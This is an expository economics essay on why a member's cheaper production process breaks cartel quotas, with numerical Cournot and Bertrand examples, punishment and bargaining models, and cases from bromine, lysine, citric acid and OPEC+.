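# How a member's cheaper process breaks a cartel: theory, historical cases and the parallel with AI agents

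## Cartels, quotas and what keeps a member inside

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output or fix prices so that together they earn more than they would by competing. Private firms usually form cartels in secret, as the big vitamin makers did in the 1990s. Governments sometimes form them openly, and the best-known example is OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. In nineteenth-century America, a cartel that shared out sales or sold its members' output jointly was called a pool. Most cartels rely on quotas, which are the output or market share that the agreement allots to each member.

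In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others last for decades. Economists had long expected cartels to fall apart quickly, because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. For a cartel to survive, its members have to agree on terms, stop one another from cheating and keep new producers out.

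Cartels also have to cope with changes among their members. In 1902, for instance, Dow Chemical, which could make bromine more cheaply than the other members, left the American bromine pool. A group of AI agents that had agreed to divide a market could face a similar problem if one of them suddenly became far more capable than the others.

### How members set quotas

Much of what economists know about the inner workings of modern cartels comes from prosecutions. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) draws on European Commission decisions about roughly 20 cartels. Harrington warns that cartels that get caught may differ from those that don't, and that the decisions reflect the prosecutor's view. In these cases, the members usually agreed on an estimate of the market's size and then divided the market among themselves.

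Cartels most often based the division on past sales. Producers of vitamins A and E froze their shares at 1988 levels. The organic peroxides cartel used sales from 1969 and 1970 to set quotas for 1971, and the citric acid producers used each firm's average sales over three years. This method appeals to members because they can check past sales and don't have to argue about who deserves what.

Cartels can also base quotas on production capacity, as some German cartels did in the 1920s and 1930s and the Norwegian cement cartel did in the middle of the century. But this can reward a member for building capacity that nobody needs.

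When history does not settle the quotas, members bargain over them. The American firm Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) entered the market for lysine, an additive for animal feed, with a large modern plant, and priced so aggressively that the average American price fell from $1.32 to $0.68 a pound. Once it had about a third of world sales, it proposed a cartel and demanded parity with the largest producer, Ajinomoto of Japan. ADM invited its rivals to inspect the plant, at some risk to its trade secrets, so that they could see how much it could make and how cheaply. It settled for about 26% of world sales, plus a disproportionate share of future growth until it caught up with Ajinomoto. Low costs can therefore win a member a bigger quota, provided the others are still negotiating.

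A quota can be a fixed tonnage or a percentage of the market. The citric acid cartel began with tonnages and converted them into market shares two months later, perhaps because shares adjust automatically when the market grows. With either kind of quota, members need to know how much the others are selling. *Cartel Sales Dynamics when Monitoring for Compliance is More Frequent than Punishment* (Harrington and Montero, 2014) describes how the citric acid producers reported their sales every month to an executive at one member, Hoffmann-La Roche. A company that sold more than its quota in a year had to buy product the following year from those that had sold less than theirs.

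### Why quotas tend to stay fixed

Members seldom change a division once they have agreed on it. In the cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives, four Japanese producers split their joint allotment in the proportions 25.2, 40.2, 15.4 and 19.2% in the spring of 1979. Harrington shows that they were still using exactly the same proportions in early 1992, although the tonnages had changed with demand.

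Some cartel agreements do let a member's share grow. In 1992 Roche, the leading vitamin producer, agreed that its only rival in beta carotene, the German firm BASF, could raise its share from 21% by one point a year, up to a cap of 30%. Most agreements don't allow for such growth, and one likely reason is that changing one member's share encourages all the others to renegotiate theirs.

Cartel members keep changing after they agree on quotas. Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2014), in *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse*, argue that forming a cartel often freezes firms in the positions they held at the time, which frustrates any member that wants to grow. Sewon, a Korean lysine producer, was building a new plant and asked for a 1995 quota of 50,000 tons when the other members were offering 39,000. It later lowered its request to 46,000, but the two sides never agreed,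 and Sewon withdrew from the quota scheme while offering to keep cooperating on prices. Chinook, a member of the cartel in choline chloride (another feed additive), opened a new factory, demanded a larger share and left when the others refused. On this evidence, neither firm had found a cheaper process, but adding capacity was enough to make each want a larger quota.

OPEC+, which joins OPEC to allies such as Russia, is a current example. It gives each country a baseline, the production level from which the country cuts or increases output. The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* explains that Iraq and the United Arab Emirates pressed for higher quotas because their capacity had grown, while capacity in some African member countries had shrunk. Angola had already quit over its target. Ministers tried to take the argument out of politics. According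 to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), in November 2025 they approved a yearly assessment of what each country could sustainably produce, done mostly by an outside consulting firm, as the basis for targets from 2027.

The United Arab Emirates left OPEC on May 1, 2026. By September it was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its May quota would have been, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). Abu Dhabi's state oil company disputes the data, and the war with Iran makes the effect of leaving hard to isolate. One analyst attributed the increase mainly to the country's willingness to take risks in restarting exports.

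Iraq stayed but disputed its capacity assessment, part of the formula that was supposed to settle the bargaining over quotas. The consultants put its capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq called too low. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the group responded on November 29 by leaving its targets unchanged and delaying the use of the new figures. The next scheduled decision is in June 2027. *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* (Waters) says Iraq was reportedly lobbying for a quota of 5.9 million, although its oil ministry denied any plan to leave.

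### Two conditions for staying

A member deciding whether to respect its quota compares the profit it earns under the quota with two alternatives. The first is its outside option, which is what it would earn if the agreement ended and everyone competed. If the quota pays less than that, the member is better off without the cartel. The second is cheating, which means selling more than its quota while the others still hold back. Cheating earns a high profit for a while, until the others punish the member by driving its profits down. The member has reason to respect its quota only if it would gain less from cheating than it would later lose from the punishment.

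A small example makes both conditions exact. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell an identical product. The market price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, so every extra unit lowers the price by 1. Each firm has a unit cost of 40 and no other costs.

If the firms act as one, they maximize (100 − Q − 40) × Q by choosing Q = 30, which sets the price at 70. An equal split gives each firm a quota of 15 and a profit of 15 × (70 − 40) = 450 per period.

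The outside option depends on how the firms would compete. The usual model for an industry that chooses quantities is Cournot competition. Each firm decides how much to make without knowing the other's decision, and the price then adjusts until everything sells. The outcome is stable when neither firm could have earned more given what the other produced. If B makes q units, A earns most by making (60 − q)/2, and the same rule holds for B. Both firms satisfy this rule only when each makes 20 units. The price is then 60 and each earns 400. Each earns 450 under the quotas, so the quotas pass the first test.

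Suppose A cheats while B keeps to 15. A's best output is (60 − 15)/2 = 22.5, which lowers the price to 62.5. A earns 506.25 and B earns 337.50.

| Situation | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their quotas | 15 | 15 | 70 | 450 | 450 |
| A cheats for one period | 22.5 | 15 | 62.5 | 506.25 | 337.50 |
| Cournot competition | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |

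If the market opened only once, each firm would cheat. Repetition makes restraint possible. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the classic source for the simplest version of this argument, the trigger strategy. Both firms keep to their quotas until one cheats, and after that they compete forever.

Whether this threat is enough depends on how much the firms care about the future. Economists measure that with a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values next period's profit against this period's. With a δ of 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. Keeping to the quota forever is worth 450 + 450δ + 450δ² and so on, which adds up to 450/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 506.25 now and 400 in every later period. The quotas therefore hold if

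450/(1 − δ) ≥ 506.25 + 400δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives 106.25δ ≥ 56.25, so δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. A firm that cheats gains 56.25 once and loses 50 in every later period. If its δ is above 9/17, the discounted losses outweigh the gain.

That standard is fairly easy to meet. A "period" here is how long a firm can cheat before the other notices and reacts. If firms discount the future only because of interest, at 10% a year, cheating would be worthwhile only if it stayed hidden for more than six years. Two equal firms that see each other's sales every month should have little difficulty keeping the cartel together.

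A cartel is harder to sustain with more firms, because each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose and more to gain by expanding. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on cartels of this kind, shows that the lowest discount factor at which the cartel holds rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows. With the same demand and costs, it is 0.57 for three firms and 0.75 for ten.

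Firms too impatient to meet the threshold can still sustain an agreement if they settle for looser quotas. At a δ of 0.4, our two firms could not sustain 15 units each, but they could sustain about 16.3 and still earn almost 447.

The firms could also punish cheating more harshly. The chapter describes "carrot and stick" strategies, in which both firms overproduce for one period after a violation and then return to their quotas. Suppose each makes 25 units in the punishment period. The price drops to 50 and each earns 250, well below the 400 it would earn under ordinary competition. A cheat now gains 56.25 and loses 200 one period later, so the quotas hold with a δ as low as 0.28. The punishment also hurts the firm that imposes it, but it is credible because a firm that refuses to take part sets off another round.

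So punishment differs from the outside option, even though both are worth 400 under the trigger strategy. A harsher punishment can deter a member that is tempted to cheat and then rejoin the cartel. It is less effective against a member that would prefer open competition, unless the others can and will keep hurting that member after it leaves.

Real cartels punish violations less harshly than the cartels in these models. A full return to competition is an expensive punishment. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels preferred to invest in monitoring their members, and tended to answer violations with negotiated payments or limited price cuts. In the American sugar industry, members either ignored violations or matched them.

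### When one member finds a cheaper process

In the example, the firms have the same costs, equal quotas suit them equally well, and nothing changes from one period to the next. A process innovation, which is a new method that lowers the cost of making an existing product, changes this. If A's unit cost falls while its quota stays at 15, A earns more than before inside the cartel, but it would also earn more than before by cheating or under open competition.

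The old quota stops holding because it is fixed while the innovator's alternatives to staying in the cartel have improved. The members' failure to agree on a new quota is a bargaining problem, and in some ways it is more puzzling. Open competition wastes profit that the members could have divided among themselves, so one would expect them to find a division that keeps the innovator in and leaves the others better off than a fight would.

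The history suggests that bargaining deserves at least as much attention as cheating. In the case studies of nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow compared, bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes, while secret cheating ended fewer than one in ten.

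## Why a fall in one member's costs breaks the old quota

Suppose firm A finds a process that lowers its unit cost from 40 to c. Firm B cannot copy the process, so its unit cost stays at 40. Both firms keep their quotas of 15, and the cartel price stays at 70.

*Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein 1996), a study of the bromine industry, describes a situation in which a technological change lowers one firm's costs and makes a previously stable agreement unstable. We can use numbers to see how far the firm's costs have to fall for this to happen.

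### A's profits inside and outside the cartel

A's profit under its quota is 15 × (70 − c), so each reduction of 1 in its unit cost is worth 15.

A's potential profit from cheating rises faster. If B keeps to 15 units, A's best output is (85 − c)/2 and its profit is the square of that output. Lowering c from 40 to 39 adds almost 23 to this profit, because A makes more than 15 units when it cheats and saves on all of them.

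A's outside option improves even faster. Under Cournot competition A makes (140 − 2c)/3 units and B makes (20 + c)/3, and each firm's profit is again the square of its output. Lowering c from 40 to 39 adds 27 to A's profit. A saves on the 20 units it makes under competition instead of the 15 in its quota, and B responds to A's lower cost by producing less, which helps keep the price up.

| A's unit cost | A under its quota | A cheating for one period | A under Cournot competition | B under Cournot competition | δ that A needs |
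|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 450 | 506.25 | 400 | 400 | 0.53 |
| 38 | 480 | 552.25 | 455.11 | 373.78 | 0.74 |
| 36.25 | 506.25 | 594.14 | 506.25 | 351.56 | 1 |
| 30 | 600 | 756.25 | 711.11 | 277.78 | none is enough |
| 10 | 900 | 1,406.25 | 1,600 | 100 | none is enough |

The last column uses the same comparison as before. A firm that gains G once by cheating and then loses L in every later period keeps to its quota when δ is at least G/(G + L). When A's unit cost falls from 40 to 38, G rises from 56.25 to 72.25 and L falls from 50 to 24.89, so the required δ rises from 0.53 to 0.74. At a unit cost of 36.25, A earns exactly as much under competition as under its quota, so L is zero and the required δ is 1, which is higher than the δ of any firm that discounts the future at all.

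The old quota fails mainly because A's outside option improves, which reduces its loss from punishment. If A's gain from cheating had risen as in the table but its loss from punishment had stayed at 50, a δ of 0.64 would still have been enough to keep A to the quota at a unit cost of 36.25.

A cost reduction of only about 9% is enough to make leaving worthwhile for A, because its quota limits how much it can sell at its new, higher margin. If A's margin at the cartel price is m = 70 − c, A earns 15m under the quota and 4m²/9 under Cournot competition. The quota profit grows in proportion to the margin, while the Cournot profit grows with its square, so a large enough cost reduction will always make leaving worthwhile, as long as the quota stays fixed and leaving means Cournot competition.

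Until costs get close to that point, a cartel that watches its members carefully can hold together. With an interest rate of 10% a year, cheating at a unit cost of 38 pays only if it stays hidden for more than three years. At 36.5, it pays if it stays hidden for more than about five months, but a cartel with monthly sales reports would notice much sooner. Below 36.25, better monitoring doesn't help, because A no longer needs secrecy and can leave openly.

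At a unit cost of 10, A earns 900 inside the cartel but would earn 1,600 in open competition. B earns 450 under its quota and would earn only 100 without the agreement, so it has far more reason than before to preserve it.

A also has very little to fear from retaliation. If A cheats, it earns 1,406.25 while B is still making its 15 units, and more once B reacts, because B's best response to such a low-cost rival is to cut back to 10 units. The two firms earn more in total by competing, 1,700 against 1,350, because the old quotas require B's higher-cost plant to make half of the output.

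B survives in this example because it has no fixed costs. If it had overheads of more than 100 per period, competition would eventually force it to close. A would then have the market to itself, make 45 units, sell them at 55 and earn 2,025. *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* finds a similar incentive in a simulated industry, where the rivals of a firm close to leaving the market have reason to break the agreement and price low enough to push it out. The table therefore understates what A gains from leaving the cartel if its rival is weak.

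### How much depends on the punishment

So far, we've assumed that a violation leads to Cournot competition. The threshold of 36.25 depends on that assumption.

Suppose instead that the firms would compete on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. Buyers go to whichever firm is cheaper, so with equal costs of 40, the firms would undercut each other until the price reached 40 and neither made a profit. While costs are equal, the threat of competition is therefore much stronger than under Cournot competition, where each firm would earn 400.

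Once A has a lower cost, it can charge just under 40 and take the whole market. Buyers want 60 units at that price, so A earns 60 × (40 − c), where c is its unit cost. This outside option rises by 60 for each reduction of 1 in A's cost, more than twice as fast as under Cournot competition, but it starts from zero. It equals A's quota profit, 600, at a unit cost of 30. If A is patient enough, it stays in the cartel until its cost falls below 30, a 25% reduction.

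The discount factor A needs also rises more slowly. If A cheats, it can now take all of B's customers, so it would charge its monopoly price. The required δ is 0.5 when costs are equal, 0.57 when A's unit cost is 38, 0.70 at 35 and 1 at 30. With a very large cost advantage, though, A does better under price competition than under Cournot competition. At a unit cost of 10, it would earn 1,800 and B would earn nothing.

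Bae (1987) and Harrington (1991) both studied cartels of price-setting firms with unequal costs and assumed that a violation leads to ordinary price competition forever. They concluded that unequal costs make a cartel harder to sustain, because the most efficient firm's profit after a breakdown grows with its cost advantage.

According to Miklós-Thal's *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (2008), that conclusion depends on the choice of punishment. The other members can credibly punish a low-cost firm more harshly than through ordinary price competition. If A violates the agreement, B can set its price at A's unit cost instead of its own. A has to match that price to keep its customers, so it serves the whole market and earns no profit. B loses nothing because it makes no sales. Neither firm can do better by changing its own price, so the punishment can continue indefinitely.

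This makes a large difference to the example. At a unit cost of 10, A's best violation would earn it 2,025 once and nothing afterwards, while its quota pays 900 every period, so a δ of 0.56 is enough to keep A in the cartel. Even at a unit cost of zero, A would only need a δ of 0.58.

The required δ is slightly above 0.5 because 70 is no longer A's most profitable price. At a unit cost of 10, A's monopoly price is 55, so by cheating it both takes B's customers and moves to a more profitable price. If the firms lowered the cartel price to 55 and still split the market equally, the required δ would be exactly 0.5, the same as for two firms with equal costs. In this sense, unequal costs need not hinder collusion.

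Miklós-Thal does find that efficient collusion, meaning collusion on terms that the firms could not both improve on, remains harder. If the firms make no payments to each other and B sells anything, such terms always set a price above A's monopoly price, which gives A the extra temptation.

These punishments require B to stand ready to sell for 10 a product that costs it 40 to make. If A ever stopped matching the price, B would lose 30 on every unit it sold. Miklós-Thal acknowledges that some readers will find this unattractive and offers two remedies. In a cartel of three or more firms, the others can take turns holding down the price. With only two, B can price below its own cost for a limited time and then return to collusion with A, provided both firms are patient enough for some collusion to work.

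The carrot-and-stick punishment described earlier falls between these cases. It can keep a patient A in the cartel until A's unit cost drops to about 32.6.

| What follows a violation | Unit cost below which no amount of patience keeps A to its old quota |
|---|---|
| Cournot competition forever | 36.25 |
| One period at 25 units each, then the old quotas | about 32.6 |
| Ordinary price competition forever | 30 |
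| B prices at A's unit cost | no such limit |

Real cartels usually punish much less harshly than Miklós-Thal's model allows, so the thresholds based on ordinary competition are probably the better guide for a large innovation. Still, the last row of the table shows that a cheaper process does not have to break the old quota.

### Who is tempted depends on how members share the market

The example assumes that A made its discovery after the firms had agreed on their quotas. Models in which the members already know about the cost difference when they divide the market can give quite different results.

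Schmalensee (1987) compared four ways for firms with unequal costs to collude. The low-cost firm can make side payments to the others. The members can share out sales at a common price, or divide the customers and let each firm charge its own price. Or they can all cut output by the same proportion from the competitive level. Lechner (2017), in *Competition vs. Collusion with asymmetric costs in Cournot Duopoly*, reworked the calculations and confirmed that the low-cost firm may do poorly out of collusion. Neither study covers whether the firms would cheat.

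A proportional cut in output shows how this can happen in our example. Suppose A already had its unit cost of 10 before any cartel existed. A would be making 40 units and B 10. If they agreed to cut both outputs by a tenth, to 36 and 9, the price would rise from 50 to 55. B's profit would rise by 35%, from 100 to 135, but A's would rise by only about 1%, from 1,600 to 1,620. A therefore has some reason to join this cartel, but it would have a strong reason to leave one that held it to 15 units.

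In *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation*, Bos and Marini (2018) prove a result that seems to contradict the argument so far. In their model, firms sell products of different quality, and higher quality may cost more to make. The cartel keeps every firm's market share at its level before collusion, and a violation leads to competition forever. Under these conditions, the firm with the lowest profit margin under competition is the most tempted to cheat. The firm with the highest margin, the natural counterpart of our innovator, is the most loyal.

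Their formula makes the pattern easy to see. If the cartel raises prices by an amount r, and a firm's margin under competition was m, the firm needs a δ of at least

(r/4)/(r/4 + m).

If the cartel raises prices by 8, a firm with a competitive margin of 6 needs a δ of 0.25, while one with a margin of 2 needs 0.5. In this model, a firm with a higher margin also has a larger market share, so it collects the price increase on more sales and loses more if the cartel collapses.

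The main difference from our example is that Bos and Marini's market shares already reflect each firm's competitive strength, whereas A's quota reflects the strength it had before its discovery. Dividing the market by past sales, as most of the cartels in Harrington's cases did, can therefore suit a firm that was efficient from the start but works against one that becomes efficient later.

However, timing alone does not make the low-cost firm the most loyal member. When the cartel cuts outputs to 36 and 9 and the punishment is Cournot competition, A needs a δ of 0.50 and B only 0.20, so A is still more tempted to cheat. Bos and Marini also assume that total sales stay the same when the cartel raises its prices, so each firm keeps its customers and gets a higher price from all of them. They show that their result still holds if a few buyers drop out. In our example, the cartel can only raise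 the price by selling less, and A has to give up four of the five units cut.

A different sharing rule can drive out the high-cost firm instead. In a model by Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita (2012), each extra unit costs a firm more to make than the last. The cartel divides output so that the final unit costs both firms the same, which minimizes their total cost. The less efficient firm gets a small share and no compensation, so it would rather compete if the cost gap is large enough. The model's formulas, set out in Saglam's *Bargaining over Collusion Profits under Cost Asymmetry and Demand Uncertainty* (2018), imply that under quantity competition the less efficient firm refuses to collude once a given output costs it about 40% more than it costs its rival.

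Saglam then lets the firms bargain over their joint profit and pay each other. Under both ways of dividing the gains that the study considers, each firm has a reason to join the cartel, however large the cost difference.

Miklós-Thal finds that with side payments, unequal costs generally make a cartel easier to sustain. At a unit cost of 10, A could make all 45 units itself, sell them at 55 and give B part of the 2,025 profit for staying out of the market. B could break the deal by undercutting A, but with its higher cost it would earn only 675 before the punishment began. A fairly small payment is enough to prevent that, and with the harshest punishments the required δ drops to 0.25. Florida dairies that rigged the bidding for school milk contracts, for example, paid members not to bid. But A and B would have to negotiate a new agreement to make such payments.

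### When members expect a discovery or cannot see each other's costs

The prospect of a cheaper process can weaken a cartel before any firm finds one. Suppose two equal firms compete on price, and in each period there is a probability ρ that one of them, with equal chances for each, makes a discovery large enough to drive the other out and end the cartel. Cheating doesn't change a firm's chance of making the discovery, so a firm that cheats today gives up only the profits it would have earned while the cartel lasted.

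The two firms can then sustain the cartel if δ(1 − ρ) is at least one half. With no chance of a discovery, δ must be at least the usual 0.5. This minimum rises to 0.56 if the chance is 10% per period and to 0.67 if it is 25%. If the chance is 50% or more, no cartel of this kind can hold.

Our example also assumed that B knows exactly how much A's costs have fallen. Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, study price-setting firms that see only their own costs, and name process innovations as one source of such private information. Each firm's cost can change from period to period, but a firm with low costs in one period is more likely to have low costs in the next. The firms can see each other's prices and can talk before setting them.

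Ideally, the members would report their costs truthfully and let the cheapest firm supply the market at a high price. But every firm wants a larger share, so a firm with high costs has a reason to claim that its costs are low.

The cartel can discourage false claims of low costs by reducing the claimant's market share later. In one of Athey and Bagwell's schemes, the firms report their costs in odd-numbered periods, and the one reporting the lowest cost gets a large share. In the next period it has to accept a smaller one. This works reasonably well if costs change often, because the firm taking the smaller share may no longer have the lowest costs.

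Having the cheapest firm sell more now and less later works badly when cost differences last, as they usually do after a process innovation. The firm that gives up sales in the second period is then probably still the cheapest, so the cartel loses much of what it gained in the first. Athey and Bagwell show that if cost differences are permanent and the firms are patient enough, the best arrangement is often for all members to charge the same high price and split the market equally, whatever their costs. The proof requires a condition on how costs are distributed, which many standard distributions meet. When that condition fails, the firms may do better to start with a period of lower prices that reveals which of them have low costs, and then divide the market accordingly.

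A cartel can have a good reason to fix equal quotas even when its members know that their costs may differ. But Athey and Bagwell evaluate this arrangement before any firm knows whether it will have low costs. They also find that the more persistent costs are, the more patient members must be to sustain it. A firm with a temporary cost advantage can accept an equal share because it may soon be the high-cost producer that the arrangement protects, whereas a firm with a lasting advantage doesn't expect to need that protection.

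## Why the members do not simply agree on a new quota

A lasting cost advantage gives the members a good reason to renegotiate. If firm A has a unit cost of 10 and firm B has a unit cost of 40, then under Cournot competition A earns 1,600 a period and B earns 100. Both earn more if they agree on new quotas of 37 units for A and 8 for B. The price is then 55, so A earns 37 × 45 = 1,665 and B earns 8 × 15 = 120.

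| Arrangement | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old quotas | 15 | 15 | 70 | 900 | 450 |
| Cournot competition | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1,600 | 100 |
| New quotas | 37 | 8 | 55 | 1,665 | 120 |

Both firms earn more under the new quotas than they would by fighting, and the new quotas are easier to enforce than the original ones. If a violation leads to Cournot competition, A would gain 16 by cheating for one period and lose 65 in every later period. B would gain 12.25 and then lose 20 per period. A discount factor δ of 0.38 is enough to deter both firms from cheating, whereas the original cartel needed 0.53.

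The firms can also bargain over a range of quotas. At a price of 55, both gain if A's quota is between about 35.6 and 38.3 units and B makes the rest of the 45-unit total.

If the cartel collapses anyway, the bargaining must have failed. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) examines the same puzzle in wars, which destroy resources that the two sides could have divided. Like states, cartel members have no court to hold them to a bargain. Levenstein notes that American cartels could not enforce many of their contracts before 1890, and that many were illegal afterwards.

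### Doubts about the new process

B may not believe that A's unit cost is 10. Suppose A announces its discovery and threatens to leave unless it gets the new quotas. If B accepts, it earns 120 whether or not the claim is true. If B refuses and the claim is true, A leaves and B earns 100. But if the claim is false, A stays in the cartel with the old quotas and B keeps earning 450. B therefore earns more on average by refusing, unless it is more than 94% sure that A is telling the truth. If B could still accept the new quotas after a short fight, it would have even more reason to refuse at first.

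Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a similar gamble between states. A state that doesn't know how willing its rival is to fight can demand more and run a greater risk of war, or demand less and settle for a worse deal. Its best choice usually carries some risk of a war that neither side wants.

A can't remove B's doubts just by repeating that its unit cost has fallen. If the cost were still 40, the new quotas would raise A's profit from 450 to 555, so A would have a reason to lie. For the same reason, announcements that don't directly affect payoffs leave the risk of war unchanged in Fearon's model. Both weak and strong states would say whatever got them the better deal, so their rivals learn nothing from the announcements.

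Proving an advantage can also weaken it. Before their war with Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians believed, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. A firm that shows rivals its secret process could help them copy it, and ADM took a similar risk when it let its lysine rivals inspect its plant.

A can also prove its claim by doing something that only a low-cost firm could afford. Levenstein argues that a price war can serve this purpose. Suppose A makes 70 units for one period. The price falls to 30, below B's unit cost, so B stops producing. If A's unit cost is 10, it earns 1,400 in that period, less than it would earn under Cournot competition but more than it earned under its old quota.

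If A's unit cost were still 40, one period at a price of 30 would lose it 700 and leave it 1,150 worse off than under the old quotas. It could then gain an extra 105 in every later period if B never discovered the truth. At a δ of 0.9, those gains are worth 945 today, so the bluff doesn't pay, and B can conclude after one period that A's costs have fallen. More patient firms need a longer price war, because a bluffer would put more weight on the later gains. At a δ of 0.95, it takes two periods.

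A smaller price cut would be much weaker evidence that A's costs are low. If A made 40 units and B cut back to 10, the price would be 50. A firm with a unit cost of 40 would still earn 400, only 50 less than under the old quotas. Levenstein adds that the price war may have to last longer if rivals can't see clearly how much the firm is selling or at what price. In bromine, Dow sold at low prices for several years before it convinced its competitors that it was a low-cost producer.

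Levenstein calls this a bargaining price war, in which one member openly breaks the agreement and the war ends with a new division of the market. A member with no new information to reveal can also start one to push the others towards a division it prefers. The Chicago and Grand Trunk, a Canadian railroad, slashed its rates in the nineteenth century because it was unhappy with its allotment in a livestock cartel. Arbitrators took its side and the dispute ended.

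Monitoring price wars have a different cause. Members see prices or sales fall and can't tell whether someone has cheated or demand is weak. They cut prices for a while to deter cheating that could otherwise pass for weak demand, then return to the agreement they already had.

In a third kind of price war, the cartel collapses. Members cheat in secret, and no threat deters them. This happened in industries such as newsprint and wire nails, where young firms had borrowed heavily to build plants with high fixed costs and needed sales immediately. In many of these industries, price wars ended only when the firms merged. Levenstein considers price wars counterproductive as signals in such industries, because the firms are too impatient to sustain an agreement afterwards.

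The bromine industry had six price wars between 1885 and 1914. Levenstein attributes two of them mainly to monitoring problems, and they lasted 12 and 6 weeks. The four attributed mainly to bargaining lasted 21 to 201 weeks.

Private information explains why such a war starts better than why it lasts for years. Powell makes this point about civil wars, in which the two sides often keep fighting long after they have learned each other's strength. Once A has sold at 30 for a few periods, B should have little doubt about A's costs. If they still can't agree, there must be another reason.

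### An innovator that keeps getting stronger

Fearon and Powell both describe how bargaining can fail even when neither side has secrets. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so its declining rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, and that it need not expect to be attacked.

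For this to happen in a cartel, a price war must have lasting effects. Under the assumptions so far, B gains nothing by fighting early, because Cournot competition now does not stop A's costs from falling later, and in every period A can offer B slightly more than B would earn by competing. But if a price war could drive A out of business, or stop it from building its new plant, B might want to fight before A's costs fell any further.

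Powell gives a condition for when this leads to a fight. Let V be the present value of all the profit that the firms could share from now on if they never fought. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be the present values of what A and B can each secure by fighting in period t. The firms cannot avoid a fight if

δM_A(t + 1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side measures how much A's position improves if it waits one period. The right side is the profit that a fight would waste. Bargaining therefore breaks down when A's position improves by more in one period than the firms would save by not fighting.

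A can offer B at most all of this period's profit and, from the next period on, whatever is left after A takes M_A(t + 1). A cannot credibly promise more, because it could get M_A(t + 1) by fighting. Its best offer is therefore worth V − δM_A(t + 1) to B. B prefers to fight if this is less than M_B(t), which rearranges to the condition above.

Suppose a cartel earns 900 a period and δ is 0.9, so V is 9,000. For simplicity, assume that profit stays at 900 as A's costs fall. Either firm can start a price war that drives the loser out for good. The war wastes a tenth of V, which leaves 8,100 for the winner. While their costs are equal, each firm has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 4,050 from fighting.

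If A's costs fall gradually, its chance of winning might rise to 60% in the next period, then to 70% and then to 80%. A can prevent a war by giving B all 900 in each of the first three periods and 252 a period after that. This is worth about 4,276 to B, more than the 4,050 it could get by fighting now. A also does better, because it keeps 648 in every later period and avoids the cost of a war.

Now suppose A's costs fall so fast that its chance of winning jumps from 50% to 80% in a single period. A is then willing to give up the whole 900 for only one period, while it is still weak. Its best credible offer is now worth 900 + 0.9 × 2,520 = 3,168 to B. B could get 4,050 by fighting, so it attacks. The left side of Powell's condition is 1,782, which exceeds the 900 on the right.

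A's costs fall just as far in both cases, but only the sudden fall causes a price war. B wants to fight first because it is losing strength, while A would rather wait. When a price war serves as a signal, by contrast, the innovator starts it, so which firm cut its price first is a useful clue to why the members failed to agree.

A larger quota could make A stronger, for instance by paying for a bigger plant. Powell examines a model of Fearon's in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it and leads to further demands. The other side gives way step by step, rather than fighting at the outset, as long as small concessions bring only small shifts in power. When war wastes a fixed fraction d of the benefits, a sudden shift in power makes war certain only if it raises one side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d). If war wastes a tenth of the benefits, this threshold is about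 11 percentage points.

Members can plan for gradual growth, as Roche did when it let BASF's share of beta carotene sales rise by one point a year. Such a plan is not enough for a sudden advance. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. An innovator could likewise license its process to its rivals. B could also avoid having to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, because A would then gain less from waiting.

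### Members who cannot pay one another

The two firms would still earn the most together if A made everything and paid B to stay closed. Their joint profit would be 325 a period higher than under competition, so any payment between 100 and 425 would leave both better off.

Without such payments, B can earn money only by producing. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* that this makes bargaining harder between firms with unequal costs. Any plan that keeps the high-cost firm producing lowers the firms' combined profit.

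At a price of 55, moving a unit of output from A to B reduces A's profit by 45 and raises B's by only 15, so A gives up 3 for every 1 that B gains. At a price of 60, the ratio falls to 2.5, which is one reason why the best agreements without payments set a price above A's monopoly price. Even these agreements bring only modest gains over competition, in which A earns 1,600 and B earns 100. A can earn at most about 1,751 if B still earns 100, and B can earn at most about 160 if A still earns 1,600.

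A therefore gains less than 10% by settling, even if B agrees to take nothing extra. Because this gain is so small, a small doubt about whether B will keep its word could make A prefer open competition.

Members of openly negotiated cartels sometimes paid one another. Under a 1908 agreement, the German bromine producers paid Dow up to $32,000 a year to stay out of Europe, according to Levenstein. Members of a secret cartel have to disguise such payments because they are evidence against them. The citric acid producers did this by buying product from one another. Martin and colleagues cite research by Clark and Houde on a Canadian gasoline cartel that transferred profit between its members by adjusting the delays when prices changed.

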